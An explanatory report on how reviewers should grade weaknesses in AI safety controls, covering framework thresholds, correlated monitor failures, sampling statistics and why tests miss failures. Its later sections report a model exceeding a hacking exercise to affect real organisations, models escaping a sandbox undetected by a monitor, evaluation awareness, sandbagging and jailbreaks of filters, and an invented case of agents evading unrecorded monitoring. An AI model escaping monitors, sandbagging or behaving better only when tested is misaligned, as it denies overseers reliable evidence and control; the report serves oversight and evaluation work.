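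The threshold works best when the framework contains numbers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes the ideal as an if-then rule, in which a model that reaches a measurable level of risk must have safeguards that reach a measurable level of effectiveness. For example, a company might promise that once a model can carry out cyberattacks unaided, the monitor will record at least 99 percent of the model's sessions. If a reviewer then measures 92 percent, the company has clearly departed from its commitment.

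Few frameworks look like that. Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 percent and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34 percent. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept. Many used words such as "severe" without giving a way to measure severity, and most attached phrases like "may consider" to important steps such as pausing development. The researchers found it hard to determine whether companies had kept such loose commitments. The scores cover only what companies have written, which is what matters for a threshold that depends on the text, though some companies may do more in practice.

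The Future of Life Institute's reviewers came to a similar view in July 2026. They noted that Meta had left thresholds undisclosed, and called xAI's thresholds "effectively non-binding" because xAI had not defined who had the authority to act on them. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the Institute borrowed SaferAI's indicators and consulted its evidence. Four of the nine companies in the *AI Safety Index* (DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral) had no framework at all, so no weakness in their controls could count as a departure from one.

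Companies can also rewrite their frameworks. The Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger limits. A weakness that breaches a framework in January might not breach the version published in March. A reviewer can guard against this by using the version in force when the company made the relevant decision, and by telling directors about any later change. OpenAI says that it presents material updates of its *Frontier Governance Framework* to a board committee and publishes its reasons within 30 days, so its directors should at least know about material changes.

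Even a precise framework covers only the problems its writers thought of. A company that finishes a required safety review two days late has departed from its framework, but one whose monitor can't see what agents do in a web browser may not have.

### Reporting everything

The main argument for reporting every weakness to the board is that anyone who selects findings can leave out an embarrassing one. A complete list also lets directors notice patterns, such as six small failures that all involve the same understaffed team.

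But directors have limited time. If a review has 200 findings, two of them grave, a committee that goes through the whole list in a two-hour meeting has 36 seconds for each. If the directors instead pick 20 findings from an unsorted list to study properly, they have about an 81 percent chance of missing both grave ones. Justice Marshall's worry about burying shareholders in trivia applies to directors too. Putting the worst findings at the top would solve the problem, but the reviewer would still have to grade the findings to know which ones belong there.

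The reviewer can preserve most of the benefit with less work by sending the committee only the serious findings and keeping a register of all findings that any director can open at any time. A director who suspects that someone has played down a finding can then look it up.

The other three thresholds fail in different cases, so combining them should work better than using any one alone. A reviewer can start with the developer's claims and decisions, which require the least guesswork, and use possible harm as a backstop. If a weakness leaves no reliable safeguard against a severe accident involving the model, the board should hear about it even if the company never made a relevant claim. Directors are also responsible for the company's published promises, so departures from the framework deserve the committee's attention when they concern a control that people rely on, while minor departures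 such as a late signature can stay in the register.

### Several weaknesses on one route

Serious accidents often happen only when more than one control fails, so a reviewer can't grade each weakness by itself. Financial auditors combine deficiencies that affect the same account. In AI safety it makes more sense to combine weaknesses that lie on the same route to harm, such as those in the barriers a thief would have to pass to steal a model's weights.

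One control can make up for a weakness in another only if both protect the same route of attack. Brundage and colleagues give the example of a company that secures its public product well but leaves its stored weights or training systems exposed. A thief would take the easier route, and an auditor who tested only the public product would reach a conclusion that was true but badly misleading.

Some industries allow offsets between unrelated risks. Ziosi and colleagues describe a principle called "globally at least equivalent", under which a company may accept one risk if it has achieved an equal or greater reduction somewhere else. That might be a reasonable way to judge a whole product, but it is a poor way to grade a single weakness, because an improvement in biosecurity filters would then hide unprotected access to the model's weights.

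A system can also have weaknesses even when each of its controls works on its own. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat window may still contribute to harm when other software links many of its actions over a long task. Brundage and colleagues summarise this as "safe components, unsafe assembly". The reviewer therefore has to test the whole system as the company runs it.

### Layers that fail together

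Developers often use several layers of protection, hoping that one will catch what another misses. This helps less when the layers fail on the same events.

Take two monitors that each miss 10 percent of bad events. Out of 1,000 bad events, the first monitor misses 100. If the monitors fail independently, the second misses 10 percent of those 100, so 10 events get past both, or 1 percent of the total. If they fail on exactly the same events, the second monitor catches none of the 100, and the combined miss rate is still 10 percent. In general:

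P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first has missed)

To measure the last term, the reviewer has to collect events that the first monitor missed and count how many the second one catches. The second monitor's overall miss rate is not a substitute for this measurement.

A shared cause can make two monitors fail together much more often, even if it explains only some of their failures. Suppose both monitors read the same activity log, and the log is down during 40 of the 1,000 bad events. Both monitors miss those 40. Each also misses 60 of the remaining 960, and if these misses are independent, they coincide about 4 times (60 × 60 ÷ 960 = 3.75). Both monitors therefore miss about 44 events, more than four times the 10 expected if all their misses were independent, although each monitor on its own still misses 10 percent.

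Adding a third monitor of the same quality that reads the same log would only reduce the total from 44 to about 40, and adding more could not bring it below 40. Repairing the log would reduce the total to about 4 with just the original two monitors. The reviewer should therefore grade the faulty log as a single weakness in the whole system, even though it might look minor in each monitor's own assessment.

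The gap between the risks from independent and correlated failures widens as layers are added. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) consider ten safety techniques that each have a 10 percent chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion. If they are perfectly correlated, it is one in ten, which is worse than using a single technique that fails 1 percent of the time. Dung and Mai also compare seven methods of making models safe and tentatively conclude that many of them would fail under the same conditions. Their comparison is theoretical, so it doesn't estimate how often this would happen.

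Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, had AI agents write many versions of a program that calculates whether to launch a missile interceptor. They ran the 48 versions that passed an initial check on a million random inputs. Two or more versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of the shared errors came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the instructions. Taking a majority vote among groups of three programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Extra layers are therefore worth having, but a reviewer shouldn't expect them to reduce failures as much as independent layers would.

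The same concern applies when a developer uses one AI model to monitor another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models. This is only indirect evidence that two AI monitors would miss the same events, because answering exam questions is very different from spotting an agent's misconduct. Still, it is a reason why a developer should have to demonstrate that its models' errors are independent.

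*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) extends the argument to testing. It argues that if similar models write a piece of software, defend it and search it for flaws, no stage will be well placed to find some of the defects. A developer that uses its own model to write, run and test a monitor may get little more protection from those three layers than from one.

### An invented case

In this invented example, a company lets AI agents work in its internal systems, and some of the agents can reach the servers that hold its model weights. A monitor should record every session so that a second program can check the record for forbidden actions. A reviewer picks 60 sessions at random and finds that the monitor failed to record 5 of them, about 8 percent. A sample of 60 gives only a rough estimate of the true rate, but if 8 percent is right and the company runs 12,000 sessions a week, about 1,000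 a week go unrecorded, though nobody knows of any harm.

Before choosing a grade, the reviewer should find out why the five recordings are missing. If the monitor drops one session in 12 at random, an agent that misbehaved in three separate sessions would have a 1 in 1,728 chance of going unrecorded all three times. If instead all five sessions ran on a group of old servers that the monitor doesn't cover, nothing on those servers is recorded, and an agent or employee who knew this could use them to avoid being recorded. The second situation is much more serious, although the sample result is 5 in 60 in both.

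Now take the thresholds in turn, with no other control in place.

**Possible harm.** An unrecorded session could end in the theft of the weights, which could do very great harm, but no one knows how likely this is. The company has about 52,000 unrecorded sessions a year. If agents attempt something seriously harmful in one session out of 10 million, there will be an unrecorded attempt about once every 190 years. At one session out of 10,000, there will be about five a year. A reviewer who accepts the lower rate might call this a control deficiency, while one who insists on ruling out severe harm would call it a material weakness. Material weakness is the safer classification because the agents can reach the weights.

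If a company states in a risk report that it records every session, a single missing recording makes that claim false. How serious this is depends on how the company used the claim. If executives allowed AI agents near the model weights because they believed the monitor would capture everything the agents did, the reason for their decision no longer holds, and the company has a material weakness. If the company claimed only to "monitor internal use", the missing recording doesn't make the claim false, and the reviewer has to check the approval memo to find out what the executives assumed.

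This gap in logging departs from the developer's safety framework if the framework promises to "log all internal agent activity", but probably doesn't if it promises "appropriate monitoring". Neither wording helps grade how serious the gap is, because one missing session in a million would also break the stricter promise.

If a developer reports every weakness to its board without grading them, a serious finding may appear far down a long list, among minor items such as an overdue training course or a spelling mistake in a policy.

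A second system, run by a different team, might compensate for this weakness. It records all network traffic from the agents and blocks any large transfer from the servers that hold the weights until a person approves it. The reviewer should test this system rather than rely on a diagram of it. The first test is whether it recorded the five missing sessions and, because five is a small sample, several dozen more that the monitor missed. The reviewer should also attempt a harmless large transfer from one of the unmonitored servers to see if the block works.

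If the second system misses 10 percent of sessions for reasons unrelated to the monitor's failures, about 100 of the roughly 1,000 sessions that escape the monitor each week will get past both. But if both systems rely on the same software to detect that a session has begun, all 1,000 may get past both. Without the block, a recording that someone reads the following week would help investigators but would not stop a theft that takes an hour.

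When the second system passes these tests, the possible harm is much smaller, and the decision to let agents near the weights probably still stands. But the company's claim that the monitor records every session remains false, as does any matching promise in its framework. The directors should hear about the weakness, but "significant deficiency" would be a fairer grade than "material weakness".

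The table applies the combined approach to several versions of the case. It is an illustration and not a standard.

| Grade | Possible test for a safety control | Version of the monitoring case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Control deficiency | The control sometimes fails, but little harm could follow and no important claim or decision depends on it | The agents handle only public documents on isolated machines, and the company claimed to record most sessions |
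| Significant deficiency | The main safety conclusion still holds, but directors would want to know | The agents can reach the weights and the company's claim is false, but a tested second system covers the missing sessions and blocks large transfers |
| Material weakness | There is a reasonable possibility that the company would neither prevent a serious failure nor catch it in time, or a major safety claim or release decision has lost its basis | The agents can reach the weights, and there is no second system or it fails on the same sessions |

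Reviewers will still disagree about borderline cases. If the second system recorded 48 of 50 missing sessions, one reviewer might consider the gap covered and another might want to know what happened in the other two. Writing down the reason for the grade at least lets a director see which assumption the reviewers disagree about and ask for more testing of it.

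## How much can a sample of tests reveal?

More testing would help settle disagreements like that one, and reviewers can use basic probability to estimate how much more to do. Nobody can examine every action of a control that handles a million a day, so reviewers rely on sample-based testing, which means drawing a conclusion about all cases from tests on some of them.

### The chance of seeing a failure

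Suppose a control fails at random once in every 1,000 uses. A single test then has a 99.9 percent chance of passing. If the tests are independent, so that one result doesn't affect the chances of another, two tests both pass with probability 0.999 × 0.999. All of 300 tests pass with probability 0.999^300, or about 74 percent. The other 26 percent is the chance of seeing at least one failure. For a failure rate p and n independent tests, the formula is:

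P(at least one failure) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

A reviewer who runs 300 tests on this control therefore has about a one in four chance of seeing at least one failure. With 3,000 tests, the chance rises to 95 percent. The table gives the same calculation for other failure rates.

| True failure rate | 60 tests | 300 tests | 3,000 tests | 300,000 tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 20 | 95% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
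| 1 in 100 | 45% | 95% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6% | 26% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.06% | 0.3% | 3% | 95% |

### What a clean result rules out

In practice the reviewer knows the test results and has to work back to the failure rate. If n tests all pass, a high failure rate is hard to believe, because it would probably have caused a failure by now. Statisticians usually look for the rate at which a clean result would have had only a 5 percent chance:

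(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost equal to −p, so n × p is about 3 and p is about 3/n. This is the "rule of three". After n tests without a failure, the reviewer can say with 95 percent confidence that the true failure rate is below 3/n. This confidence level means that a control that failed more often than 3/n would pass all n tests less than 5 percent of the time.

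For a sample of 60, the limit is 3/60, or 5 percent. The PCAOB's sampling standard, *AS 2315*, uses the same numbers in an example. An auditor who can tolerate a 5 percent failure rate and finds no failures in 60 items may conclude that the risk of the true rate being higher is acceptably low.

That may be good enough for invoice approvals, but a control that handles a million agent actions a day with a 5 percent failure rate fails 50,000 times daily. Even at a rate of 1 in 100,000, it fails ten times a day. To rule out a higher rate, the reviewer needs about 300,000 tests without a failure.

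The rule gives an upper limit on the failure rate, not an estimate of it. A control that fails once in 1,000 uses will usually pass 60 tests, and its limit will then be 5 percent, the same as for a perfect control. Drug researchers have the same problem with side effects that no patient in a trial has suffered. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule can make an unobserved side effect look more common than it is. The opposite mistake is to treat "no serious adverse effects were seen" as proof of safety. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises asking how thorough the detection methods were, how many patients the researchers studied, and for how long. A director could ask much the same questions of a reviewer who reports a clean test.

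### Five failures in 60 tests

If a control fails 5 of 60 tests, the best single estimate of its failure rate is 5/60, or 8.3 percent. The standard 95 percent interval runs from 2.8 to 18.4 percent. Rates outside that range fit the result badly. If the true rate were 2.8 percent or lower, a sample of 60 would contain five or more failures at most 2.5 percent of the time, and five or fewer would be just as rare if the true rate were 18.4 percent or higher.

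The lower end of the range means that a good control is very unlikely to have produced this result through bad luck. A control that failed 1 percent of the time would produce five or more failures in only about one sample in 2,900. The upper end means that the true failure rate could be more than twice the headline figure. In the invented monitoring case, the estimate is 1,000 unrecorded sessions a week, but the true number could be anywhere from about 330 to 2,200.

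If four times as many tests produced the same proportion of failures (20 in 240), the interval would narrow to between about 5 and 13 percent, half as wide. The board should ask whether the extra precision would change its decision. If it would order a repair even at a failure rate of 3 percent, it can do so without waiting for more tests.

### How auditors choose a sample

Before testing a control, an auditor sets a tolerable rate, the highest failure rate at which they would still rely on the control as planned. The PCAOB suggests 5 percent or less when the auditor relies heavily on the sample, and 10 percent or more when other tests support the same conclusion.

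The auditor also chooses a confidence level. GAO (2026), the US Congress's audit agency, generally uses 90 percent in its manual for auditing federal bodies, because its auditors also learn about the controls from interviews, observation and direct checks of the accounts. At 90 percent confidence and a tolerable rate of 5 percent, 45 items without a failure are enough. An auditor who expects some failures needs a bigger sample from the start. Under the manual, the auditor can accept one failure in 78 items, two in 105, and four in 158.

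GAO says that expanding a sample after finding a failure is generally not appropriate unless the auditor planned for it in advance. One reason is that it makes a weak control more likely to pass. A control that fails 5 percent of the time has about a 10 percent chance of passing a test of 45 items. That chance rises to about 14 percent if an auditor who finds one failure can test another 33 items and use the limit for 78. A reviewer of AI controls should likewise decide the number of tests beforehand and report any later additions.

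Population size hardly affects how much a random sample reveals about the failure rate, unless the population is small. Sixty random tests give almost the same information about the failure rate among a million actions as among 10,000, but a 5 percent rate means 50,000 failures in the first case and 500 in the second. The tolerable failure rate for an AI control should therefore depend on how often the control operates and how much harm one failure could do.

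How the auditor picks the items matters much more. In a random sample, every item has a chance of being picked, so the auditor can project the result onto the whole population. In a judgemental selection, the auditor picks items that look interesting, and GAO allows conclusions only about those items. Suppose a reviewer suspects that staff ignore alerts at weekends, checks 20 weekend alerts and finds 5 unread. The finding is useful, but it doesn't show that staff ignore a quarter of all alerts.

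Under *AS 2315*, auditors individually examine any items for which they cannot accept the risk of sampling, and sample from the rest. A reviewer could check every agent session that accessed the model's weights and take a random sample of the others. If different offices or groups of servers run separate versions of a control, each version needs its own sample.

The list the reviewer samples from must also be complete. The PCAOB notes that an auditor can't find missing transactions by sampling the recorded ones. Likewise, a reviewer who samples from a monitor's own log will never select a session that the monitor failed to log, so the reviewer needs another list, such as the servers' records of when each session began. If the evidence for a selected item is missing and the auditor can't check the item another way, the auditor ordinarily counts it as a failure, which keeps a company from improving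 its results by losing records.

### Why testing alone cannot show very high reliability

Engineers of safety-critical software have studied this problem for decades. For civil airliners, a common requirement is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked how much testing it would take to show that a computer system had reached such a level. They considered an observer who starts with no knowledge of the system and watches it run for T hours without a failure. The chance that it will run for another t hours is then:

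P(no failure in the next t hours) = T / (T + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 without one is one half. For the same chance of a billion hours without a failure, the observer must first watch a billion failure-free hours, which would take about 114,000 years.

Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Engineers running one copy continuously would wait an average of about 1.14 million years to see a failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would still wait an average of about 114 years.

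Repairing each fault as it appears doesn't solve the problem. In test data from a military-style command and control system, Littlewood and Strigini found that the total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the average time between failures grew less than fourfold. Frequent faults show up early and get fixed, so those that remain are rare and hard to find. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and only more testing can show that it hasn't.

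A good record with similar products adds some confidence, but not much. If a team's method has succeeded on all ten of its previous projects, and an observer knows nothing else about it, the same kind of calculation gives an 11 in 12 chance of success on the next. The remaining chance of failure, about 8 percent, is far too high for a system that must not fail more than once in a billion hours. Mathematical proofs can help, but they apply to a formal description of the system, which may not match the real one.

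One reasonable objection is that AI developers can test much faster than aircraft engineers could, because they can run many copies of a model at once and score the results by computer. Butler and Finelli's own calculations show that speed matters. If a system receives only one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the required testing takes 16 days.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accepted that cheaper computing had made much longer tests feasible, but said the main doubt then becomes whether the test equipment and the program that decides what counts as a failure can be trusted. They also denied setting a fixed limit on what testing can show, saying that the limit depends on the system, the available evidence and the budget.

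If a control handles a million actions a day, a target of at most one failure a year means a failure rate of no more than 1 in 365 million. By the rule of three, the reviewer needs about 1.1 billion tests without a failure, as many actions as the control handles in three years. A computer might be able to run them if each test is short and easy to score. If a person has to spend a minute reading each result, the work would take one full-time employee more than 9,000 years.

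### Estimating how many flaws nobody has found

All of these calculations estimate how often a known control fails at a defined task, not how many kinds of weakness exist. If a monitor catches a forbidden command in all 300,000 tests, the reviewer has learned a lot about typed commands but nothing about what agents do in a web browser.

Biologists use a method called capture-recapture to estimate how many animals they haven't seen. They catch some frogs in a pond, mark and release them, then return later and catch some more. If a third of the second catch carries marks, the first catch was probably about a third of all the frogs. *The Undiscovered* (Geer, 2015) explains how this method might apply to security flaws in software.

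Suppose two reviewers separately examine the same safety control. One finds 12 flaws, the other finds 10, and 4 flaws appear on both lists. The second reviewer found 4 of the first reviewer's 12, or one third. If that reviewer also found one third of all the flaws, and found 10, the total must be about 30:

Estimated total = 12 × 10 ÷ 4 = 30

Together they have seen 12 + 10 − 4 = 18 different flaws, so about 12 remain undiscovered. Geer recommends a version of the formula that works better for small numbers, (13 × 11 ÷ 5) − 1, which gives a total of about 28 and leaves 10 undiscovered. Both figures are rough. Under the simple formula, an overlap of 3 would give an estimate of 21 undiscovered flaws, and an overlap of 6 would give only 4.

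The estimate depends on several assumptions:

- The reviewers work independently and don't share hints.
- They can tell when two descriptions refer to the same flaw.
- The control doesn't change between the reviews.
- Each reviewer is equally likely to find any of the flaws.

The third assumption fits poorly with software under active development. *Vulnerability Forecasting (2020)* warns that the estimate may have little value if a team changes its code so quickly that it adds flaws faster than it fixes them.

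The last assumption almost never holds, and when it fails, the formula usually underestimates the number of flaws. For example, a control might have 10 obvious flaws that every reviewer finds and 100 obscure ones that each reviewer has a 10 percent chance of finding. On average, two reviewers would each find 20 flaws (10 obvious and 10 obscure), and their lists would overlap on the 10 obvious flaws and about 1 obscure one. The formula gives 20 × 20 ÷ 11, or about 36 flaws in total. The reviewers have already found 29, so the estimate implies that about 7 remain, when the real number is about 81. The estimate is too low because the obvious flaws increase the overlap.

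The estimate can also be too high. If one reviewer specialises in browsers and the other in network security, their lists will hardly overlap even if each has found nearly everything in their own field.

Researchers have tried to relax these assumptions. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting (2018)* describes four versions of the model, which allow for differences between flaws, between testers, both, or neither. Another approach groups flaws of similar difficulty and makes an estimate for each group, but this works only if at least two reviewers find some of the same flaws in each group. Geer suggests at least three independent attempts to break into the same system.

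No version of the estimate can count a flaw that every reviewer is certain to miss, because such a flaw affects neither the lists nor their overlap. The estimate also doesn't measure severity, so any of the 12 undiscovered flaws in the example could be a material weakness. It is most useful as a warning, because two competent reviewers whose lists barely overlap have probably missed many flaws. A large overlap is much weaker evidence that they have found nearly all of them.

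### Forecasting rare behaviour from a small sample

A developer may test a model with a few thousand queries and then release it to users who send billions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025), written mostly by Anthropic researchers, tries to predict what will happen at the larger scale. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a query that a model refuses 999 times might still produce a harmful answer on the next attempt. The researchers therefore estimated the probability of a harmful answer to each test query, instead of just recording whether one answer was harmful.

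They found the highest probabilities tend to rise in a regular way as the number of queries grows. In an invented example, the worst of 10 queries has a 10^−8 chance of producing a harmful answer, the worst of 100 has a 10^−4 chance, and the worst of 1,000 has a 10^−2 chance. The exponent halves each time the number of queries grows tenfold. If the pattern continues, the worst of 10,000 queries will have a 10^−1 chance, or 1 in 10. The researchers fitted a trend of this kind to the ten highest-scoring queries in each test set and extended it.

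The researchers tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. Across all their forecasts of the worst query, 72 percent were within a factor of ten, but some of the others missed by a lot, and the average error was a factor of about 50. The method underestimated the risk 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler statistical model.

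A forecast within a factor of ten is useful for deciding whether to hold back a release for more testing, but it is too imprecise to show that a model meets a strict limit. Jones and colleagues studied simulated deployments at most a thousand times larger than their test sets, because generating billions of queries to check a forecast would have cost too much. They also assumed that users would send the same kinds of queries as the testers, but real attackers change their approach when a query fails.

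Later research has reduced the computation needed to measure the probability of rare responses. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five openly available models. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6 percent of the requests when the researchers took only its single most predictable response. When they took 10,000 responses to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 percent of the requests. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3 to 17.9 percent.

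To avoid generating so many responses, the researchers altered each model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, then corrected for the change. If the altered model gives a particular harmful answer 1,000 times as often as the original, each instance counts as one thousandth of an occurrence. This technique, called importance sampling, matched the results of ordinary testing with 10 to 20 times fewer responses, and could estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 responses. It requires access to the model's internal workings, which an outside reviewer may not have.

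In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) use the original model rather than an altered one. They pause it while it is writing its answers and shift the remaining effort towards the unfinished answers that seem most likely to become harmful. They report that this gives more efficient and reliable estimates than ordinary sampling.

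Methods for estimating probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion are hard to compare, because ordinary sampling can't provide the true answer to check them against. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation (2026)* proposes a way of scoring estimates that can penalise underestimates more heavily than overestimates. This suits safety work, where an estimate that is too low could lead a company to release a dangerous model.

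These methods all need a definition of the harmful behaviour before testing starts, so they can't reveal a kind of failure that nobody has thought to look for. Their results also depend on how the queries are worded. Angell and colleagues found that harmless-looking changes to a request could raise or lower the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. A precise estimate for one wording may therefore be badly wrong for a user who asks the same thing in different words.

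## Why do tests of AI safety controls miss more than the arithmetic suggests?

The sampling calculations assume that a reviewer can draw cases at random from a complete list, that testing a case doesn't change it, and that the control stays the same afterwards. An auditor checking a year's invoices can come fairly close to meeting these conditions, but a reviewer of AI safety controls usually can't. Most departures from them make a clean result look more reassuring than it should.

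### No complete list of cases

No one has a list of everything users might ask a model, or everything an agent might do with a computer. Evaluators write test cases for some of these, and their results describe those cases. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Alex Mallen of the non-profit Redwood Research says it is "very difficult" to ensure that results show much beyond the test settings. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluations at Stanford, adds that the problem grows when evaluators test systems of several agents instead of a single model, because the results can vary for more reasons.

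For example, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The usual 95 percent interval for that rate is about 10 to 36 percent, but it applies only to more runs of the same exercise, with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. Nobody knows how to convert it into a rate for ordinary use.

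Even a list of past events can have gaps. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts (records of a model's sessions) from hacking tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. It found three of the four cases in which Claude models had accessed other organisations' systems. The fourth was in a set of transcripts that also involved internet access but that the search had missed, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Sampling the original 141,000 transcripts could not have revealed it.

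Evaluators with little time must also leave some settings untested. NPR reports that SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' knowledge of biology, agreed to a five-day evaluation of OpenAI's Astra model but received four working days. It reduced the scope of its work. According to a voluntary standard for evaluators, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 working days.

### Attackers look for the weak spot

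A random test estimates how often a control fails on typical inputs. If a safeguard fails on one input in 300,000, ordinary users will rarely get past it, but an attacker who finds that input can use it repeatedly and share it.

In February 2025, Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* reported two trials that show how much a search can change the result. The company had built filters that check users' messages and the model's answers, and block help with weapons such as chemical agents. The trials tested whether anyone could find a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets a model to answer a whole set of forbidden questions.

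| Trial | Participants | Estimated hours | Universal jailbreaks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bounty programme, two months | 183 | More than 3,000 | 0 |
| Public trial, one week | 339 | About 3,700 | 1 |

The public trial was easier for participants in some ways. They had eight forbidden questions to get answered instead of ten, and an automatic grader quickly told them whether an answer was detailed enough. A real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, though in normal use it could have repaired them as attacks appeared.

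The two results are compatible even without these differences. If people find one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours on average, there is about a 44 percent chance that they will find none in 3,000 hours. The bounty programme's failure to find one was therefore weak evidence that none existed. This calculation assumes that every hour is equally likely to succeed, which favours the filters, because attackers learn from their failures. In the public trial, the filters held for five days, and then four participants got through all eight questions in the last two days. Anthropic judged that only one of the four had used a truly universal method.

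In May 2025, Anthropic started another bounty programme, open by invitation only, to test the filters on Claude Opus 4 (*Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*). Safeguards across the industry have since become harder to break. The time testers at the UK's AI Security Institute needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold improvement, according to the British government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The testers still found a way to bypass every system they tested.

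A safeguard that passes one competent reviewer's tests can still fail another's. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports that FAR.AI, a security research non-profit, found no universal jailbreaks in Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. FAR.AI used publicly documented techniques and described its standard as a minimum. AISI found universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 Sol, according to МирТесен's Russian-language post *Британский институт безопасности выявил серьёзные уязвимости в модели OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol*.

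The attacker may also be the model. In December 2026, AISI published an experiment in which it told models to escape from a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what they can reach. A monitor read the models' actions but not their written reasoning. The Chinese news site ifeng reported that in the most weakly protected sandbox, a pre-release Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped undetected in 45 percent of the runs in which it tried, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64 percent of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16 percent of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

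A report on this experiment could reasonably give a board either figure, 45 or 16 percent. The 45 percent figure is more relevant to a model that is trying to escape, while the 16 percent figure combines the monitor's performance with the model's tendency to refuse.

### Models that notice the test

A model may behave better when it suspects a test, unlike an invoice, which stays the same whether or not an auditor reads it. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96 percent of runs in one of AISI's tests, the pre-release Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

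Suppose a reviewer runs 300 tests on such a model and sees no misbehaviour. Taken at face value, this rules out a failure rate above about 1 percent. But at AISI's rate, the model would have considered the possibility of a test in 288 runs, leaving 12 in which it did not. Those 12 clean runs rule out only failure rates above about 22 percent when the model doesn't suspect a test. Getting 300 runs without suspicion would take about 7,500 runs in total, and those 300 might still be unusual.

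This calculation gives no weight to the runs in which the model suspected a test, which may be too strict. A model can suspect that it is being tested and still act as it otherwise would. It may also have the same suspicion in ordinary use, which would make testing and ordinary use more alike than they seem. But a model can also recognise a test without writing this down, so it may have recognised the test in some of the 12 runs too.

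The reviewer most needs to know how much a model's behaviour changes when it treats a situation as a test. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activity and found that in 43 percent of audit transcripts, Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test and let this influence a real choice. The figure for the earlier Claude Opus 5 was 32 percent. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gave little or no estimate of the direction or size of the resulting change in behaviour. A director who knows only the 43 percent figure can't tell how far to discount the clean results.

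Experts can disagree about this even when they study the same incident. After the hacking exercise, both AISI and Anthropic found that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5. They disagreed on whether improved training or awareness of the test explained the difference, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The improvement would probably carry over to real use if it came from training, but it might not if the models behaved better because they noticed the test.

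If a model suspects it is being tested, its good behaviour is weaker evidence, but its bad behaviour can't be discounted in the same way. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the exercise in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was attacking were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The researchers recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

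A related problem is that a model could do badly on purpose in tests of dangerous skills, which researchers call sandbagging. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic said in its August 2026 risk report that a model might do this to improve its chances of release or reduce the monitoring it faces. The low score would then lead the company to choose weaker controls than it needs.

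None of this shows that today's models systematically deceive their testers. Mallen told NPR there is "pretty strong evidence" that current AI systems aren't gaming their tasks to pursue goals beyond them. That evidence makes long-running deception less likely, but a model could still behave better in a test for simpler reasons, as a driver slows down near a police car.

### What outsiders cannot see

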